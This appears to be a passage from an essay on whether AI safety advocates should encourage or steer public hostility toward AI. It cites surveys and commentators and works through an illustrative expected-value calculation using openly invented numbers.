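*Artificial Debates* expects an opportunistic political force to organize people around this feeling and demand a ban. It cites a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults that identified two groups, together 45% of the population, who are overwhelmingly worried about AI. The post argues that these people need only a party or movement to join, not persuasion. It adds that the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people liked drinking.

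The trend is less certain than these writers suggest. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, and Navigator found opinion of AI improving in October 2026. The growth in 2026 was mainly in the attention AI received and the number of organized groups competing to use that attention.

People who accept the prediction still disagree about what to do. Alex McCoy of Humans First wants safety advocates to join the organized groups that will shape any law. Transformer argues that the movement's insularity left room for lobbyists and populists to step in. Leicht, by contrast, sees little to gain from building a movement if the public already supports regulation, and thinks one could make real support look bought. *Artificial Debates* argues that people should start talking about AI's everyday usefulness now, because anyone who did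 so after a backlash would look like a servant of the companies.

If safety advocates are too few to affect how much public hostility there is, they may also be too few to steer it. The best reply is that steering can take fewer people. A handful of experts with a finished bill could influence what angry legislators pass, even if they had no part in causing the anger. This would again be the inside strategy, with public hostility supplying the political will.

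### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these beliefs can lead two people with the same fear to opposite strategies.

Suppose two strategists agree that a real slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, that displacing a good law would add 3, and that provoking faster development would add 2. They disagree only about how likely encouraging hostility is to cause each result.

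| Result of encouraging hostility | Change in risk | First strategist's chance | Second strategist's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real slowdown | −8 points | 15% | 3% |
| A good law displaced | +3 points | 20% | 40% |
| Faster development | +2 points | 10% | 20% |
| **Expected change in risk** | | **−0.4 points** | **+1.36 points** |

To get the bottom row, multiply each change in risk by its chance and add the results:

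First strategist: (0.15 × −8) + (0.20 × 3) + (0.10 × 2) = −0.4

Second strategist: (0.03 × −8) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.20 × 2) = +1.36

The first strategist should encourage hostility and the second should oppose it. The second expects hostility to do 1.6 points of harm, so the chance of a slowdown would have to reach 20% for the expected benefit to equal the harm (0.20 × 8 = 1.6). The first expects half as much harm, so the chance would have to reach only 10%.

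With these numbers, the two strategists should spend most of their time arguing about whether hostility can produce a slowdown. If the first adopted only the second's 3% chance of a slowdown, encouraging hostility would add 0.56 points of risk instead of reducing it. Adopting only the 40% chance of displacing a good law would also reverse the conclusion, adding 0.2 points. Adopting only the 20% chance of faster development would still leave a reduction of 0.2 points.

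The two strategists can still disagree about encouraging hostility even if it will grow anyway. The chances in the table are only those that a campaign adds. If the campaign accounts for only a tenth of the hostility, and its effects shrink in proportion, the results fall to a 0.04-point reduction in risk and a 0.136-point increase. But suppose the second strategist decides that hostility is coming regardless, and that joining the angry coalition would cut the chance of displacing a good law from 40% to 20%. Joining would then reduce the risk by 0.6 points, so the same person could refuse to encourage hostility and still work to steer it.

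The calculation leaves out violence, partisan sorting, and the effect on experts' credibility if a campaign makes false claims. It also leaves out the benefits of AI that a slowdown would delay, and what campaigners could have achieved by spending their time on briefings instead. It treats the three results as separate, although the law that hostility puts at risk might itself cause a slowdown. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in the matter might support mobilization even if the total came out slightly against it.

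The model also assumes that every slowdown reduces the risk by the same 8 points, whether it is a short American pause or ten years of international cooperation. Landau-Taylor would reject that figure altogether. If delay does nothing to reduce the risk, encouraging hostility has only downsides in this model, however likely it is to slow AI down.
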